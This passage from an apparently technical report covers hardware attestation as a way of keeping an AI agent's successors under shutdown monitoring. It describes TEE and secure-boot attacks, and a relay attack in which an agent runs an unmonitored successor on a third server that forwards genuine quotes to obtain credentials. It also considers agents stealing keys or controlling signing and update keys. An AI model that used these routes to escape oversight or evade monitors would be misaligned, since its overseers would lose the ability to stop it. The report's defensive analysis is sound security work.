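The company already needs an inventory that matches each TPM to a server, and it could keep a similar list for TEEs. Intel says platform owners can show which machines they control by identifying the machines' certificates during attestation. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are introducing lists of approved processors or location checks.

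In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the organisation reads the permanent identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then checks that the identifier in the report, or in the manufacturer's certificate, matches one that the organisation has signed. An attacker with a key stolen from a machine outside the organisation can forge every measurement, but the report still fails the second check because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to a chip whose identifier the organisation hasn't signed.

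In tests on rented Intel servers, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm processors, though Sakurai used an emulator for Arm's design because no production hardware was available. AMD's own scheme is mainly for cloud providers, while Intel's should be open to any owner but covers only Intel chips.

Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's own machines, so the system would not detect an interposer that a technician had fitted to the second server. The agent must not control the key that signs these certificates, just as it must not control the list of approved hashes.

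### Attacks that need only software

Software attacks are a more likely route for an agent with no helpers. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, from 2023, as the first software-based attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against changes to data. It also lists a flaw Google found in how AMD processors checked signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. The check used an insecure hash, so an attacker could load malicious microcode on machines running SEV-SNP. A successor's kernel and monitor could then match their approved hashes even though the processor running them no longer behaved as designed.

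Moving the evidence to a TPM would not remove this kind of risk. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, an attack on the core of TPM attestation that did not require physical access.

Manufacturers can fix many of these flaws with updates, so the verifier should check which updates a machine has without relying on the machine's own report. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits. The WhatsApp app now reads the patch level from data signed by AMD, which compromised firmware cannot forge, and enforces a minimum level set in the app's own code. The verifier that checks the successor AI could do the same, and people would raise the minimum after each important update.

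The software that verifiers use can also have flaws. GitLab's *GHSA-9r4w-jg96-92mv* (2026) records a bug in Go-Attestation, a Google software library that helps verifiers interpret start-up measurements. The library misread one type of list in the start-up log, which could let an attacker insert a hash into the list of trusted measurements. This could happen even if the TPM, the key and the signature were all sound.

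### Signatures that stayed valid

BlackLotus, malware that researchers analysed in 2023, got past secure boot without breaking a signature. It used the kind of rollback that Keylime describes, bringing its own copies of old Windows start-up files. Fully updated computers still accepted these files, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw in them more than a year earlier.

In the other case, which the security company Binarly made public in 2024 and named PKfail, manufacturers had shipped hundreds of computer models with a test key as the platform key. The platform key controls which other keys secure boot trusts. The test key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked online. Anyone with the private half and sufficient access to one of these computers could approve their own start-up code.

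The company's procedure would handle both cases better than secure boot does. The old Windows files and the attacker's own code would each have a different hash from the approved version, so the quote would not match. This protection requires an intact root of trust, and the operators must have removed the vulnerable version's hash from their list. If that hash is still listed, the verifier will accept the vulnerable version, as the firmware did in the BlackLotus attack.

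A machine can get around a revocation by presenting information that predates it, so Meta puts an expiry date on almost everything. It publishes a signed list of revoked software every three hours, and each signature lasts 24 hours. A server that held back the newest list could therefore keep using a revoked component for about a day at most. Approvals for the base virtual machine also expire after some weeks, even if nobody revokes them. These limits require a clock that the host computer cannot turn back, so Meta uses a protected counter in AMD's processor and sets it from an authenticated time source.

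The company could use shorter periods for a monitor with a known flaw. It would also need to be able to revoke a chip. Sakurai points out that a manufacturer may take time to withdraw its endorsement of a compromised machine. An organisation that has signed its own certificates can cancel one immediately.

### Relayed reports

Even a genuine quote from an uncompromised chip can mislead the key broker if it comes from the wrong machine. For example, the approved monitor might be running on the second server while the agent has started another successor, with no monitor, on a third. The third server requests credentials from the broker, forwards the broker's nonce to the second server, and passes back the genuine quote it receives. The nonce is fresh, the signature is valid and the hashes match, so the broker gives the credentials to the successor that has no monitor.

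The usual defence is to bind the report to the connection by including something specific to that connection in the signed data. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden examined such bindings for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet traffic. The main paper is *Intra-handshake.fail*, written with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet and accepted by the ESORICS security conference in 2026. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main paper's results and records what happened afterwards.

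The researchers considered systems that produce the attestation during the handshake, the opening exchange in which two computers agree on encryption keys. The seven bindings used four values: a random number already in the handshake, a separate nonce for attestation, a value that both sides derive early in the exchange, and the server's public key. Four bindings used one value each, and the other three used combinations. The researchers modelled all seven in ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol, and found that none prevented relaying.

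Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, traces the problem to timing. TLS creates its keys in stages, and a report can be bound to any of three:

1. the secret that the two computers first agree on
2. the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake
3. the keys that encrypt the data they exchange afterwards

The broker would send its credentials under the last set of keys, which depend on the whole exchange up to the point where the server has proved its identity. A report signed during the handshake is made too early to cover that whole exchange, and extends to the second stage at best. The broker would then have evidence about a machine whose identity it has not yet confirmed.

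If the report contains a hash of the server's public key, the third server can use the report only with the matching private key, which should exist only on the second server. In the model, the attacker has obtained that key. The agent core on the second server might steal it by exploiting the kernel, or somebody might extract it physically, as Chuang and colleagues did on AMD hardware. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the catalogue entry for the flaw in one product, rates its severity 7.5 out of 10 but classifies the attack as complex and local.

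False reports matter even when a machine has leaked its private key and is therefore already compromised, because a brief compromise should not give an attacker lasting access. Trail of Bits makes this point about an earlier flaw in Meta's system, whose reports contained no fresh value from the client. An attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely. With such a flaw, if the company lost control of one server for an hour, it could admit unmonitored successors from then on.

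### Affected products and fixes

The researchers first told a vendor about the flaw in October 2025. By September 2026, the position was as follows:

| System | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a high-severity advisory in March and two critical ones, for related flaws, in August |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's proof of concept | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published an advisory in July; still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |
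| Privasys | Published advisories in September and moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | Still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |

Meta had changed its binding from the handshake's random number to an attestation nonce combined with the server's public key, but this combination is also one of the seven. The October 2026 edition of its white paper still describes a report that covers both values. However, Meta creates a new key pair for every request and publishes a list of authorised host machines, so an attacker would have to steal a short-lived key from one of Meta's own servers. That should make the attack considerably harder.

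Trail of Bits' review had not found the relay problem. Sardar and colleagues argue that reviews without formal analysis may miss such subtle flaws. They also compare severity scores and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. This comparison is less convincing because TEE.fail and WireTap have no scores. Intel and AMD had declared such attacks out of scope.

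The proposed remedy is to attest after the handshake is finished, so that the report can cover the keys that protect the data. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on this approach, though its formal analysis was not complete. This order suits the company's procedure, because a server that renews its permissions every few minutes has to send reports after the handshake anyway.

Other researchers have proposed different fixes. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) binds the report to the temporary public value the server creates for each connection, without changing the TLS software. The attestation software attests a value only if a connection on the same machine is using it, so the third server could not get its own value attested by the second. *PRA-TLS* (2026) has two protected programs each derive a key that depends on the machine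 they run on. One encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it. If a relay has sent the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails.

Unlike a WhatsApp user, the company could also connect the broker to each server by a dedicated cable and record which TPM belongs at the end of each one. If the third server relayed a quote from the second, the quote would come from the wrong TPM for that cable. A certificate showing only that a machine belongs to the company would not be enough, because both servers belong to it. The method depends on an accurate wiring record and would be impractical for rented machines.

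Sardar and colleagues also warn that a successful attestation of an AI agent is one input into governance and does not establish that the agent remains under effective control, which also depends on whether people can still intervene. A company that fully prevented relaying would therefore still have to test the stop signal.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Most of these defences protect a server by controlling who gets near it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes building protection into the hardware itself. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would sit inside a sealed enclosure with all its memory and a guarantee processor. Everything into or out of the chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could report on or block the chip's work.

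An attacker would have to open the enclosure to install an interposer. If sensors detected the attempt, the device would erase its secrets, including the private key that signs its reports, so that the attacker could not use the key to forge them. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by burning out a large number of microscopic fuses. The tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely, which is important if an agent might want to destroy the company's hardware.

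The proposal is meant to let rival states verify each other's AI development, so its protection is intended to hold even against governments. Applying it to successor AIs is an inference. The shutdown monitor could run on the guarantee processor, in a position like that of NVIDIA's Sentry but with physical protection. A monitor on the server's main processor would gain much less protection, because that processor and its memory would be outside the enclosure.

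The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if none arrived. This would limit how long a flawed version could stay in use. The signed Windows files that BlackLotus exploited had no such limit. The company would have to prevent the agent from controlling these updates.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare four ways to build such a system:

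| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the chip or its board | Hardest to remove or bypass | Needs the manufacturer's help and years of preparation |
| Parts added to existing accelerators | Quicker, and possible for other companies | Easier to separate from the accelerator |
| New firmware | No new hardware | Physical interference can defeat the signature check on some devices |
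| Software in a TEE on the server's processor | Quickest | Relies on existing hardware security |

In 2025, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on the software method for producing a credible record of how a developer had trained a model. This method is the closest to practical use, but it depends on the kind of TEE that Chuang and colleagues broke later that year.

Built-in circuits would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development. If manufacturers began at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034. The designers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which only the quicker methods could have achieved. Older accelerators would still work without the protection,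 and a successor could use them if it got access.

Secure boot, confidential GPUs and encrypted links already exist. Petrie and Aarne also mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. They present the guarantee processor and its enclosure as designs, and their list of 25 requirements shows that much remains to be done. The enclosure must resist determined attackers without overheating the chip, making repairs impractical or raising false alarms. Outsiders must be able to confirm that it contains no back door. If nothing more than a tamper-evident seal were ready in time, inspectors could later discover that someone had opened a device, but the seal would not stop that person from running a successor on it.

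The enclosure would not show whether the factory built the chip correctly. Someone could divert chips before a supplier added the guarantee processor, or alter the processor itself. The proposal therefore calls for an open design and a supply chain that every party relying on the devices can monitor. Putting the guarantee processor on the same piece of silicon as the AI chip would make diversion harder, because a factory could not easily make one without the other. A company that buys a few hundred accelerators could not monitor the supply chain alone and would have to rely on the manufacturer or an independent auditor.
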